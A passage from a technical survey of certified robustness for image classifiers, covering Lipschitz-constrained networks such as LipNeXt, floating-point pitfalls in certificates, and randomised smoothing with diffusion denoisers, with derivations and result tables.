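Training can reduce the number of splits, as it does for the certified networks, but does not remove the bottleneck. Konstantin Kaulen, who proposed the certified-training benchmark, ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each of its six networks, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. At a budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, only about 1.3% of the images timed out. At 2/255, the standard-width network reached 66.04% certified accuracy, with 6.58% of images unresolved. A wider version had higher clean accuracy but only 60.28% certified accuracy, with 14.33% unresolved. Its true robust accuracy could be anywhere from 60.28% to 74.61%, so nobody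 yet knows which network is more robust.

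## Networks built to have a small Lipschitz constant

Verifiers work out how far a trained network's score can fall. Another approach is to build the network so that its score can't change quickly anywhere. Certifying an input then takes one run of the network and one division.

### From a slope limit to a certificate

The Lipschitz constant L of a score f is the largest ratio of the change in the score to the norm of the change in the input. If δ has norm at most ε, then

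|f(x + δ) − f(x)| ≤ L‖δ‖ ≤ εL.

For an input x in the positive class, the worst-case score is at least f(x) − εL, so the robust radius is at least f(x)/L.

For a linear score, L is the dual norm of the weights and the bound is exact. For a smooth or piecewise linear score, the change from x to x + δ is the average gradient along the straight line between them multiplied by δ. By Hölder's inequality, this change is at most ε times the largest dual norm of a gradient on the line. From the point where the gradient's dual norm is largest, a short step in the worst direction changes the score at a rate equal to that norm, so L is the largest dual norm of any gradient.

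For the example network under the ∞-norm, L is 4, which gives the earlier bound of −1.5 at ε = 1. The Lipschitz bound certifies budgets below 0.625, while the true radius is 0.875.

With several classes, L usually bounds the change in the whole list of scores relative to the change in the input. Suppose we measure both changes in the p-norm. The margin of class y over class j is the dot product of the scores with a vector that has 1 for y, −1 for j and zeros elsewhere. The q-norm of that vector is 2^(1/q), so the margin can fall by at most 2^(1/q)εL. The factor 2^(1/q) is 1 when p = 1, √2 when p = 2 and 2 when p = ∞. *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks* (Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues, 2019) derives the √2 geometrically. For example, the scores (1, 0) have a margin of 1, and the nearest tie is (0.5, 0.5), at a distance of 1/√2.

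Using a single Lipschitz constant for all the scores can give a certified radius much smaller than the exact one. The three-class linear example has a 2-norm constant of about 4.57 and a smallest margin of 0.5, so this rule certifies a radius of 0.5/(√2 × 4.57) ≈ 0.077. Computing a separate constant for each margin gives the exact radius of 0.2.

### Why multiplying the layers' norms is loose

Each linear layer can enlarge a change in its input by a factor of at most its operator norm, and a ReLU never enlarges one. The product of the layers' operator norms is therefore an upper bound on L that takes almost no time to compute.

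In the example network under the ∞-norm, the first layer has norm 2 and the output layer has norm 3. Their product is 6, so the bound at ε = 1 is 2.5 − 6 = −3.5, and only budgets below about 0.417 are certified. The output could fall by 6 only if both pre-activations rose by 2 at once, which no single input change can cause. Interval bounds are loose for the same reason. This error can recur at every layer of a deep network. If the bound for each of ten layers is 1.5 times too large, their product is about 58 times too large.

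Under the 2-norm, the product of the layers' norms is exact for the same network. The norms are √2 and √5, and their product, √10 ≈ 3.16, equals the 2-norm of the steepest gradient, (−3, −1). They are equal because the first weight matrix stretches every direction by the same factor, so the input change that it maps to the output layer's most sensitive direction is stretched as much as any other.

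### A semidefinite estimate and local constants

ReLUs can also make the product of the layers' norms a loose bound. The function f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1) equals 0 for x < 0, x for 0 ≤ x ≤ 1, and 1 for x > 1, so its Lipschitz constant is 1. Each of its two layers has a 2-norm of √2, so the product is 2.

The product ignores the fact that a ReLU's output moves in the same direction as its pre-activation, and by no more. Suppose the input changes by u and the two hidden outputs change by a and b. Both a and b lie between 0 and u, so a(u − a) and b(u − b) are never negative. Now

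u² − (a − b)² = 2a(u − a) + 2b(u − b) + (u − a − b)².

No term on the right is negative, so the change in the score, a − b, is at most u in absolute value. This proves that L is at most 1.

Fazlyab and colleagues introduced LipSDP, which searches for such proofs automatically. It gives each hidden unit a multiplier of zero or more, which is 1 for both units here, and looks for the smallest L such that L² times the squared input change, minus the squared output change and minus the weighted unit terms, is a quadratic that is never negative. As with the S-lemma, this search is a semidefinite programme.

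For networks with one hidden layer, computing the LipSDP bound took 5 seconds with 500 units and 12 minutes with 3,000. Fazlyab and colleagues also bounded a network of 500 layers and 50,000 units in about 12 minutes by splitting it into five-layer blocks and multiplying the blocks' constants, which makes the bound somewhat looser. *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) still describes LipSDP as the tightest bound with a polynomial-time guarantee, but far less scalable than multiplying norms.

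The most accurate version in the original paper is unsound. It added constraints on pairs of units, assuming that the difference between two outputs changes in step with the difference between their pre-activations. This fails when one unit is on and the other is off, because raising both pre-activations by 1 leaves their difference unchanged but changes the difference between the outputs by 1. *Scalable Lipschitz Estimation for CNNs* (2024) credits Pauli and others with the disproof. *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (Abdeen, Kekatos and Jin, 2025) avoids the problem by keeping one multiplier per unit, as in the proof above.

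A local constant limits the slope only near the input. In the example network, neither unit can switch at an ∞-norm budget of 0.25 or less, so the local constant there is 2. On any straight path from the origin, the score falls at a rate of at most 2 for the first 0.25 and at most 4 after that. For a budget ε above 0.25, the worst-case score is therefore at least 2.5 − 0.5 − 4(ε − 0.25) = 3 − 4ε, which certifies budgets below 0.75 instead of 0.625. However, a verifier must compute local constants again for every input. Sampling gradients near the input is quicker but can miss the steepest one, so it doesn't give a certificate.

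### Layers that preserve length

Better estimates of the Lipschitz constant have limited value if the network's output really does change quickly with its input. Near one CIFAR-10 photograph, Brau and colleagues found that the margin of an ordinary 56-layer network fell from 10.2 to zero within a 2-norm distance of about 0.07. A network built to have L = 1 had a certified radius of 0.24 for the same photograph.

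The usual design makes every layer 1-Lipschitz under the 2-norm, so the whole network is 1-Lipschitz however deep it is. Dividing each weight matrix by its largest singular value achieves this, but the other singular values may be much smaller, in which case signals shrink from layer to layer. Orthogonal weight matrices avoid this shrinking because all their singular values equal 1, so they preserve the length of every vector. A product of orthogonal matrices is also orthogonal, so the linear layers together preserve length too.

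Brau and colleagues sort the ways of training such layers by where the constraint acts:

- A penalty in the loss pulls each weight matrix towards an orthogonal one. Training may stop short of exact orthogonality, and then the layer's norm is only close to 1.
- A parameterisation computes an orthogonal matrix from unconstrained parameters θ. One choice is exp(θ − θᵀ), which for two-by-two matrices is a rotation by an angle that training can adjust freely. The network has to compute this map, and its gradient, at every training step.
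- The optimiser itself can move only along the set of orthogonal matrices.

Convolutions, which apply the same small set of weights at every position in an image, take extra steps to make orthogonal. A Fourier transform turns a circular convolution into a separate matrix for each frequency, and a parameterisation can make each of these matrices orthogonal, but the transforms add computation to every layer.

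The activation function also affects which functions the network can represent. ReLU is 1-Lipschitz but sets negative values to zero, so a stack of norm-limited layers with ReLUs can't represent even |x| without reducing its slope. MaxMin avoids this by sorting pre-activations in pairs, larger first. This only reorders the numbers, so it preserves the vector's length. Another solution is to keep ReLU and add the layer's input to its output. One such layer computes x − 2ReLU(x), which equals −|x|. Brau and colleagues cite a 2025 proof that 1-Lipschitz networks of this kind can approximate any single 1-Lipschitz score on a bounded region.

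Attention, the central operation of transformers, multiplies functions of the input together, so it has no finite Lipschitz constant and does not fit this scheme. Lipschitz substitutes for attention exist, but Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

### LipNeXt: from millions to billions of parameters

Most earlier Lipschitz networks had at most a few hundred million parameters, and the gains from making them larger soon levelled off. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) trained models with one and two billion parameters by reducing the computation needed to train orthogonal layers.

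Their optimiser multiplies each orthogonal matrix by exp(A), where A is a small matrix with Aᵀ = −A, so the result is also orthogonal. Computing the exponential exactly is slow, but at the low learning rates that suit large models, A is tiny and I + A + A²/2 approximates exp(A) well. Multiplying this approximation by its transpose gives I + A⁴/4 instead of I. They use it only when A has norm below 0.05, which keeps the error under two millionths, and include more terms of the exponential's series for larger steps. The errors accumulate, so the optimiser replaces each matrix with the nearest orthogonal one at the end of every pass through the data. Without this correction, certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 36/255 fell from 73.2% to 72.3%.

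LipNeXt also avoids convolutions. Hu and colleagues state that a single-channel convolution with wrap-around edges preserves length only if it has exactly one nonzero weight, equal to 1 or −1. Such a convolution just shifts the image. The claim is true for small kernels, although the printed proof does not establish it, but it fails when the kernel is as wide as the image. For example, the weights 2/3, 2/3 and −1/3 preserve length on a ring of three pixels. LipNeXt therefore mixes the channels with an orthogonal matrix, shifts some of them by one pixel in each of four directions, and undoes the mixing. It then applies another orthogonal matrix and an activation that takes the absolute value of three quarters of the channels.

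Shifting a quarter of the channels worked best in the comparison, with 85.0% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10. With no shifts, accuracy fell to 62.2% because information could not move between positions. Shifting every channel gave 79.0%, perhaps because the network then lost information about position.

The table gives CIFAR-10 results by 2-norm perturbation budget. AOL and SLL use layers that become nearly orthogonal during training. LiResNet penalises an estimate of the network's Lipschitz constant, and BRONet builds orthogonal convolutions with Fourier transforms. The networks in the last three rows were also trained on images from a generative model.

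| Model | Parameters | Clean | Certified at 36/255 | At 72/255 | At 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AOL | 136 million | 71.6% | 64.0% | 56.4% | 49.0% |
| SLL | 236 million | 73.3% | 64.8% | 55.7% | 47.1% |
| LiResNet | 83 million | 81.0% | 69.8% | 56.3% | 42.9% |
| BRONet | 68 million | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% |
| LipNeXt | 64 million | 81.5% | 71.2% | 59.2% | 45.9% |
| LipNeXt | 256 million | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
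| BRONet, generated images | 68 million | 87.2% | 78.3% | 67.4% | 54.5% |
| LipNeXt, generated images | 256 million | 88.2% | 79.2% | 68.0% | 54.9% |
| LipNeXt, generated images | 512 million | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |

These budgets are small. A perturbation of size 36/255, spread evenly over the 3,072 entries of a CIFAR-10 image, changes each entry by about two thirds of one brightness level. When none of the networks uses generated images, the older AOL and SLL still certify more images than LipNeXt at 108/255, but their clean accuracy is much lower.

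On ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, Hu and colleagues trained a separate model for each budget.

| Model | Parameters | Clean, trained for 36/255 | Certified at 36/255 | Clean, trained for 1 | Certified at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51 million | 45.6% | 35.0% | 18.8% | 14.2% |
| BRONet | 86 million | 49.3% | 37.6% | | |
| BRONet, generated images | 86 million | 52.3% | 40.7% | | |
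| LipNeXt | 1 billion | 55.9% | 40.3% | 40.2% | 21.1% |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | 57.0% | 41.2% | 41.0% | 22.4% |

The improvement at a budget of 1 is large, but the only earlier Lipschitz model in the comparison is small. At a budget of 36/255, the two-billion-parameter LipNeXt's certified accuracy is only half a percentage point higher than that of a BRONet trained with generated images, which has less than a twentieth of the parameters. LipNeXt's clean accuracy is almost 5 points higher.

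Larger networks still do better. On a subset of 400 ImageNet classes, widening a 32-layer LipNeXt from 1,024 to 4,096 channels raised certified accuracy at a budget of 1 from 22.9% to 30.0%. Extra depth stopped helping at about 64 layers. LipNeXt also trains quickly for its size. One pass through ImageNet took 8.9 minutes for the billion-parameter version, compared with 10.5 minutes for the 86-million-parameter BRONet.

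### Does the limit cost accuracy?

Dividing a classifier's scores by its Lipschitz constant L makes L = 1 and, as with a linear score, leaves every prediction and radius unchanged. Requiring L = 1 therefore doesn't by itself prevent a network from separating similar images of different classes, despite the common objection that the scores of a Lipschitz network can't change quickly enough to do so.

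The training loss, however, depends on the scale of the scores. Suppose a two-class network has L = 1, and two images of different classes are 2 apart in the 2-norm. The margin can change by at most 2√2 between the two images, so if both have the same margin, it is at most about 1.41. The cross-entropy loss is then 0.22 per image, even though both are classified correctly. If L is 32, the margins can reach 45 and the loss is almost zero. At L = 1, training can therefore keep lowering the loss by widening the margins of easy images while doing worse on images near the boundary.

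Many methods divide the scores by a number called the temperature before computing the loss. Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues (2026) point out in *LiST* that training with a temperature of 1/32 has the same effect as raising the Lipschitz constant L to 32. In their experiment, a network trained with L at about 32 was the best calibrated, meaning that its confidence most closely matched how often it was right. It was also much more accurate than one trained with L = 1. Their method finds such a value automatically. After each pass through the data, it finds the temperature that would calibrate the network on held-out images and divides L by it. Changing the temperature after training is not enough, because it rescales the margins and L together.

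This reply refutes the claim that L = 1 itself lowers accuracy, but certifying a large radius does lower it. If two images of different classes are less than 2ε apart, a classifier cannot classify both correctly and certify both at radius ε. With the same architecture and limit on L, the two-billion-parameter LipNeXt has 57.0% clean accuracy when trained for a budget of 36/255 and 41.0% when trained for a budget of 1.

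Another part of the gap comes from a shortage of training data. Adding generated images raised the 256-million-parameter LipNeXt's certified accuracy at 108/255 from 43.3% to 54.9%, and also raised its clean accuracy. Brau and colleagues cite a measurement on CIFAR-10 in which doubling the training set added about 5% to certified accuracy each time. Even so, the best clean accuracy in the CIFAR-10 table is 92.7%, well below the 99% that ordinary networks reach.

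### Why the ∞-norm needs different units

Most of this work concerns the 2-norm because many matrices preserve it. The only matrices that preserve the ∞-norm of every vector are those that reorder its entries and flip their signs, so training cannot change one into another gradually.

Limiting the norm without preserving it works badly. A layer is 1-Lipschitz under the ∞-norm if the absolute weights of each unit add up to at most 1, so each unit computes something like an average. Suppose a classifier must detect whether any of d binary inputs is 1. Turning on one input changes the average by only 1/d, so a threshold on the average gives a radius of 1/(2d). The maximum of the inputs is also a 1-Lipschitz function, and thresholding it at 0.5 gives a radius of 0.5. *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* proves that no network of norm-limited layers and one-input activations,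 whatever its size, can achieve a radius above 1/(2d) on this task. MaxMin networks can, but they need more than log₂ d layers to find the largest of d inputs.

Each unit in an ∞-distance net outputs ‖x − w‖_∞ + b, the distance from its input x to a trainable point w, plus a bias b. If b and every entry of w equal −c, for a large enough c, the unit outputs the largest entry of x. By the triangle inequality, each unit is 1-Lipschitz in the ∞-norm. A whole layer is too, because the ∞-norm of the change in its outputs is the largest change in any single output. As *Towards Certifying L-infinity Robustness using Neural Networks with L-inf-dist Neurons* (2021) notes, the construction fails for other norms. For example, when the input to two identical 2-norm units changes by 1, both outputs can change by 1, so the pair changes by √2.

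*Boosting the Certified Robustness of L-infinity Distance Nets* (2021) certifies an input when half its margin exceeds ε, because of the factor of 2 for the ∞-norm. These nets can approximate every 1-Lipschitz function on a bounded region, but they are hard to train because the distance is far from smooth. SortNet, which had the highest certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 among the networks compared earlier, replaces the maximum with a weighted sum of the sorted values, with geometrically shrinking weights. It avoids sorting during training by randomly dropping values and taking the largest that remains, which equals the weighted sum on average. On handwritten digits, it certified 98.14% of images at ε = 0.1 and 93.40% at ε = 0.3.

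A 2-norm certificate implies one for the ∞-norm, but with a much smaller radius. For a CIFAR-10 image, a 2-norm radius of 108/255 guarantees an ∞-norm radius of only 1.95/255. The largest LipNeXt in the CIFAR-10 table certifies 55.8% of images at that 2-norm radius, while the best relaxation-trained ReLU networks certify about 65% at an ∞-norm radius of 2/255. There are also semidefinite estimates of the Lipschitz constant designed for the ∞-norm. In *A Quantitative Geometric Approach to Neural-Network Smoothness*, Wang, Prakriya and Jha (2022) found theirs tighter and more scalable than earlier tools. They warn that training with a loose estimate can reduce accuracy significantly.

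### Certificates for networks that round

Rounding can invalidate a Lipschitz certificate in two places: the calculation of L and the running of the network itself.

Many programs estimate a matrix's 2-norm by power iteration, which repeatedly applies the matrix to a vector and approaches the norm from below. Stopping early gives too small an L and too large a radius. Gram iteration approaches the norm from above, so its estimate is safe to use even when stopped early. For the three-class weight matrix W, whose norm is about 4.565, measuring how much W stretches the direction (1, −1) gives 4.53, which is too small. The fourth root of the sum of the squared entries of WᵀW gives 4.577, which is a safe upper bound. Brau and colleagues describe a certifier whose flaws caused it to label 98.42% of handwritten digits as robust at a 2-norm budget of 1.58, when most of them were not.

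The second problem remains even if the program calculates L exactly. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested a formally verified certifier that uses exact fractions and assumes the network does too. Its certificates failed on networks running in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. The first failures occurred only for inputs placed almost exactly on a decision boundary, at budgets of about two millionths or less. A search of the test images at standard budgets found no failures.

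Murray then changed the weights to add 1,000,000 to every unit in the last hidden layer and cancel the effect in the output layer. This leaves L unchanged and hardly affects the function in exact arithmetic. But 32-bit floating-point numbers near a million are 0.0625 apart, so rounding errors are larger than the small differences that determine the class. The digit classifier kept 98.33% accuracy, and the certifier still approved 9,549 of the 10,000 test images at a budget of 0.3. For 24 of those, Murray found another image within the budget that the network classified differently. The same change produced 204 false certificates for pictures of clothing and 370 for CIFAR-10.

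Rounding makes the score jump in steps, so two inputs can be arbitrarily close and still have scores that differ by a fixed amount. Using a larger Lipschitz constant therefore can't account for rounding error. Murray's certifier instead keeps the Lipschitz constant L of the network in exact arithmetic and requires the margin to exceed εL plus a separate allowance for rounding. The allowance covers the error at the input and at every other point in the ball, and the certifier also checks that no number grows too large to store. Running the network in 64-bit arithmetic to measure the actual error can shrink the allowance.

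The table gives the resulting certified robust accuracy for 32-bit networks. HIGGS is the particle physics dataset.

| Dataset | 2-norm budget | Ignoring rounding | With rounding allowance | With measured errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.3 | 95.40% | 95.17% | 95.31% |
| Clothing | 0.25 | 79.54% | 78.47% | 79.08% |
| HIGGS | 0.1 | 62.69% | 59.13% | 61.97% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 35.95% | 16.96% | 27.52% |

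The drop is largest on CIFAR-10 because the rounding allowance grows with the length of the input, which can be about 207 times the perturbation budget on that dataset. A network with the same hidden layers, trained on handwritten characters, has a ratio of 35 and loses less than one point. Each certificate took at most 16 milliseconds to compute on a laptop.

Allowing for rounding error did not reduce the number of inputs Murray's certifier could certify in 64-bit arithmetic, but in 16-bit arithmetic the certifier could certify none. LipNeXt trains in a 16-bit format, and its certificates assume exact arithmetic. It is unknown how much of LipNeXt's certified accuracy would remain after allowing for rounding error, because Murray's certifier handles only fully connected ReLU networks.

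## Certifying large image classifiers with random noise

Randomised smoothing treats the network as a black box, so it needs no special layers, unlike Lipschitz networks, and does not slow down as the number of undecided units grows, unlike complete verifiers. It runs the network on many copies of the input, each with random noise added, and returns the class predicted most often. Mathias Lecuyer and colleagues used this idea to train the first certifiably robust classifier for ImageNet. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) then proved the best possible guarantee for smoothing under the 2-norm in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*.

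### The radius of a majority vote

Let f be the original network, or base classifier. The noise adds an independent, normally distributed number with mean 0 and standard deviation σ to every entry of the input. The smoothed classifier g returns the class that f is most likely to give a noisy copy of x. Call this class A and its probability p_A. If p_A is above one half, no perturbation with a 2-norm below

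R = σ·Φ⁻¹(p_A)

can change the prediction of g. Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function Φ. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.99) ≈ 2.33, because a standard normal variable is below 2.33 with probability 99%. With σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.99, the radius is about 1.16.

To prove this, we need to know how far the probability of A can fall when an attacker moves the input by δ. The noisy copies keep the same bell-shaped distribution, but its centre moves from x to x + δ. At a point x + z, the new probability density divided by the old one is

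exp((δ·z − ‖δ‖₂²/2)/σ²),

which depends on z only through δ·z.

If we know nothing about f except p_A, we have to allow for the worst base classifier, which assigns class A to a region that has probability p_A before the move and the lowest possible probability after it. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, this region consists of the points with the lowest ratio of the density after the move to the density before it. We can turn any other region of probability p_A into this one by swapping points with a high ratio for points with a low one, which lowers the probability after the move. Since the ratio rises with δ·z, the worst region is the half-space where δ·z is below some threshold. The worst base classifier is therefore linear, with a boundary perpendicular to δ.

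The rest of the proof needs only one dimension. Before the move, δ·z/(σ‖δ‖₂) is a standard normal variable, so the threshold for it is Φ⁻¹(p_A). After the move its mean is ‖δ‖₂/σ, so the probability of A is

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖₂/σ).

The worst-case probability of A is above one half exactly when ‖δ‖₂ is below σ·Φ⁻¹(p_A). In the example, a perturbation of 2-norm 1 can lower the probability of A from 99% to 63% at worst.

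The bound is tight because a linear base classifier attains it. No method can certify a larger radius from p_A alone, although a method that uses more information about the network might.

The result is also a Lipschitz certificate. Cohen and colleagues point to later proofs that, for every base classifier, Φ⁻¹(p_A) as a function of the input has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/σ. If we treat Φ⁻¹(p_A) as the score, dividing it by 1/σ gives R.

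With several classes, the runner-up's probability p_B can improve the radius to

(σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

If σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.6 and p_B = 0.1, this is 0.38, whereas the formula that uses only p_A gives 0.13.

### The two example classifiers

Smoothing a linear classifier doesn't change its predictions. If the score is f(x) = w·x + b, the score of a noisy copy of x is normally distributed around f(x) with standard deviation σ‖w‖₂, so the original class always wins the vote. Its probability is p_A = Φ(|f(x)|/(σ‖w‖₂)), and substituting this into the formula for R gives |f(x)|/‖w‖₂, which is exactly the dual-norm radius for any σ. For the example classifier at (1, 0.5) with σ = 0.5, p_A is Φ(0.4) ≈ 0.655 and the radius is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2.

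For the example network at the origin, the two pre-activations are independent under this noise, so we can calculate p_A by numerical integration. At σ = 0.5, p_A is about 0.986, which gives a certified radius of 1.10. The original network's 2-norm radius is 1.107, and the nearest boundary point is (1.05, 0.35). At σ = 1, the certified radius falls to about 0.96 because more of the noisy copies reach parts of the boundary that bend around the origin.

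### Sampling, confidence limits and abstention

For a large network, nobody can calculate p_A exactly. Cohen and colleagues estimate it as follows:

1. Classify 100 noisy copies and take the most common class as the candidate.
2. Classify 100,000 fresh noisy copies and count how many receive the candidate class. Reusing the first 100 would favour a class that had won by luck.
3. Compute a lower confidence limit for p_A, chosen so that it exceeds the true value with probability at most α = 0.1%.
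4. If the limit is above one half, return the class and the radius that the limit gives. Otherwise, abstain.

Suppose σ = 0.5 and 99% of the copies receive class A. The certified radius is then about 0.67 with 100 copies, 0.99 with 1,000 and 1.11 with 10,000, and it approaches 1.16 as the number of copies grows.

The number of samples also caps the certified radius. Even if the classifier assigns all n copies to the same class, the lower confidence limit is α^(1/n), so the radius cannot exceed σ·Φ⁻¹(α^(1/n)). The table gives this cap for α = 0.1%.

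| Noisy copies | Largest radius | Largest radius at σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.50σ | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 2.46σ | 1.23 |
| 10,000 | 3.20σ | 1.60 |
| 100,000 | 3.81σ | 1.91 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.35σ | 2.17 |

Increasing the number of samples from 10,000 to a million raises the cap on the certified radius by only about a third. Certifying a large radius therefore requires a large noise level σ, but heavier noise makes images harder to classify. With σ = 0.25, a classifier certifies many images at small radii but none beyond 0.95, even with 100,000 samples. With σ = 1, it can certify larger radii but makes more mistakes on unaltered images.

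Using the runner-up's probability requires confidence limits for several classes at once. The standard correction divides the permitted error α by the number of classes, which is 1,000 for ImageNet. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) describes a method that usually reduces the effective number of classes to between 3 and 5, without extra runs of the network.

### ImageNet with noise and denoisers

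A network trained on clean photographs usually fails on very noisy ones. Cohen and colleagues therefore trained a ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on images with added noise. It certified 49% of ImageNet test images at a 2-norm radius of 0.5 and 37% at a radius of 1 in 2019. A perturbation of 2-norm 1 can change 1,000 colour values by about 8 brightness levels each.

*Denoised Smoothing* (2020) instead places a custom-trained denoiser in front of an existing classifier, so the classifier needs no retraining. Smoothing uses only the classifier's predictions, so it can also protect a commercial image-recognition service whose network is not public. On ImageNet, the method's certified accuracy was lower than that of a network trained on noisy images.

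Better denoisers removed this disadvantage. A diffusion model is an image generator that learns to remove noise of many strengths. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, combined a public diffusion model of 552 million parameters with a public classifier of 305 million, without training either. For each noisy copy, they found the step of the diffusion process whose noise level matched σ, rescaled the image to suit the model, and ran the denoiser once. The classifier then labelled the result.

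Diffusion models normally remove noise over many steps, which produces sharper pictures. But the standard process also adds fresh random noise at each step, and the model can then add details that belong to another class. Removing the noise in a single step gives a blurrier but more faithful image. A sampler that adds no fresh noise did better than a single step on CIFAR-10, but it ran the diffusion model 35 times per copy.

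Training a denoiser on many noise levels also improves its performance at each level. Carlini and colleagues trained several diffusion models on CIFAR-10 and tested an ordinary classifier on their output at σ = 0.5. The classifier's accuracy was 60.1% with a denoiser trained only at that level and 72.3% with one trained on the full range of levels.

The denoised images still differ from real photographs, especially when σ is large. In *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) fine-tune the classifier on denoised images that are hard to classify. To produce these images, they start from random noise and adjust it by gradient steps to raise the classifier's loss on the denoised image.

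The table shows certified accuracy on ImageNet by 2-norm radius, with clean accuracy in brackets. Most rows use a different σ for different radii.

| Method | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1 | Radius 2 | Radius 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues (2019) | 49% (67%) | 37% (57%) | 19% (44%) | 12% (44%) |
| *Denoised Smoothing* (2020) | 33% (60%) | 14% (38%) | | |
| Carlini and colleagues (2022) | 71.1% (82.8%) | 54.3% (77.1%) | 29.5% (60.0%) | 13.1% (60.0%) |
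| Hedayatnia and colleagues (2025) | 74% (79%) | 64% (79%) | 40% (68%) | 29% (68%) |

(Cohen and colleagues list σ = 0.5 and a clean accuracy of 57% for radius 2. This must be a misprint, because 100,000 samples cap the radius at 1.91 for that σ. Carlini and colleagues give the clean accuracy as 44%.)

The 2025 figures are the highest in the table, but they come from only 100 test images, so the 74% has a margin of error of about 9 percentage points. Carlini and colleagues used 1,000. A fairer comparison is with a classifier that Hedayatnia and colleagues fine-tuned on ordinary denoised images. It certified 68% at radius 0.5, 59% at radius 1 and 22% at radius 3. Training on the hardest noise probably helps, but 100 images are too few to measure by how much.

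Smoothing certifies far more images than the largest deterministic networks do. At radius 1, the two-billion-parameter LipNeXt certifies 22.4% of ImageNet images with one run per image. Carlini and colleagues certified more than twice that share with smoothing, using 10,000 runs per image.

### A different noise level for each image

The best σ varies from image to image, but choosing it separately for each input can invalidate the proof. If an attacker's perturbation changes the chosen σ, the votes on the original and perturbed images use different noise levels, and the formula no longer applies.

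Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, prove that the certificate holds if σ is constant throughout the certified ball. They train one network to predict the best σ and smooth it too, which gives a radius where its choice cannot change. A second smoothed network then classifies the image using that σ, which gives another radius. The final radius is the smaller of the two, and the chance of a false certificate is at most the sum of the two error probabilities.

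On CIFAR-10, one model with this method performs well at both small and large radii. Certifying an image with 10,000 noisy copies took 22.6 seconds on average, compared with 14.1 for ordinary smoothing. The ImageNet results are less convincing. The method certified 60.6% of images at radius 0.5 and 48.0% at radius 1, well above an earlier method with variable noise, but in the same experiments a fixed σ of 0.5 with no fine-tuning certified 64.4% and 52.4%. The method beat the fixed σ only at radius 2, where it certified 17.0% of images and the fixed σ certified none.

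### Noise for other norms

Gaussian noise suits the 2-norm because its density is the same in every direction. For the 1-norm, uniform noise often works better. Suppose the noise in each entry is uniform between −b and b, so that the noisy copies fill a cube. Moving the input by δ moves the cube, and the share of the old cube outside the new one is at most ‖δ‖₁/(2b). The winning probability cannot fall by more than that share, so the certified 1-norm radius is

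2b(p_A − 1/2).

If the noise has standard deviation 0.5 and p_A = 0.7, this radius is 0.35. Gaussian noise with the same standard deviation and p_A gives 0.26, although it gives the larger radius when p_A is above about 0.93.

*Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (2020) compares many noise distributions in this way. According to *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026), the 2020 paper's method with uniform noise certified 59.4% of CIFAR-10 images at a 1-norm radius of 1. The better of two methods with Laplace noise, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than Gaussian noise, certified 38.8%.

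No choice of noise works well in high dimensions for p above 2. A 2-norm certificate of radius R implies a p-norm certificate of radius R/d^(1/2 − 1/p) for an input with d entries, which is R/√d for the ∞-norm. An ImageNet input of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 entries, so a 2-norm radius of 1.16 guarantees an ∞-norm radius of 0.003, less than one brightness level. Guaranteeing the usual ∞-norm radius of 8/255 would require a 2-norm radius of about 12.

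*Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (Kumar, Levine and colleagues, 2020) shows that other independent noise cannot do much better than Gaussian noise. The proof uses a base classifier that depends only on the sum of all d entries. Independent noise with standard deviation σ changes this sum by about σ√d, because most of the noise cancels. An attacker who moves every entry by t in the same direction changes the sum by td, so the attacker can change the vote with a t of roughly σ/√d. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.99 and ImageNet inputs, the theorem limits the certifiable ∞-norm radius to about 2.3 brightness levels for any such noise, three times what Gaussian noise achieves.

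*Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* (2020) extends the limit to noise whose entries depend on one another. For a fixed ∞-norm radius, the noise variance in at least 99% of the entries must grow in proportion to d, so the noise eventually obscures the image as d increases. Blum, Dick and colleagues conclude that certifying a 2-norm radius and dividing it by √d is close to the best smoothing can do. *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* proves a similar limit.

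These proofs cover guarantees that use only the vote probabilities and hold for every base classifier. They do not rule out a better ∞-norm certificate that uses a particular network's structure, as linear relaxations do.

Dimension is less of a concern under the 2-norm. For Gaussian noise, the upper bound on the certified radius is about 5σ in any dimension. *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) concludes that the radius shrinks as d grows, because the bound it cites contains the factor 5/√d. But the bound multiplies this factor by the typical length of the noise, which is about σ√d, so the factors of √d cancel. Larger images can also tolerate more noise. Averaging blocks of 4 by 4 pixels divides the standard deviation of the noise by 4, so an image enlarged from 56 to 224 pixels on each side can keep its visible content at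 four times the σ.

### A guarantee for the vote, with high probability

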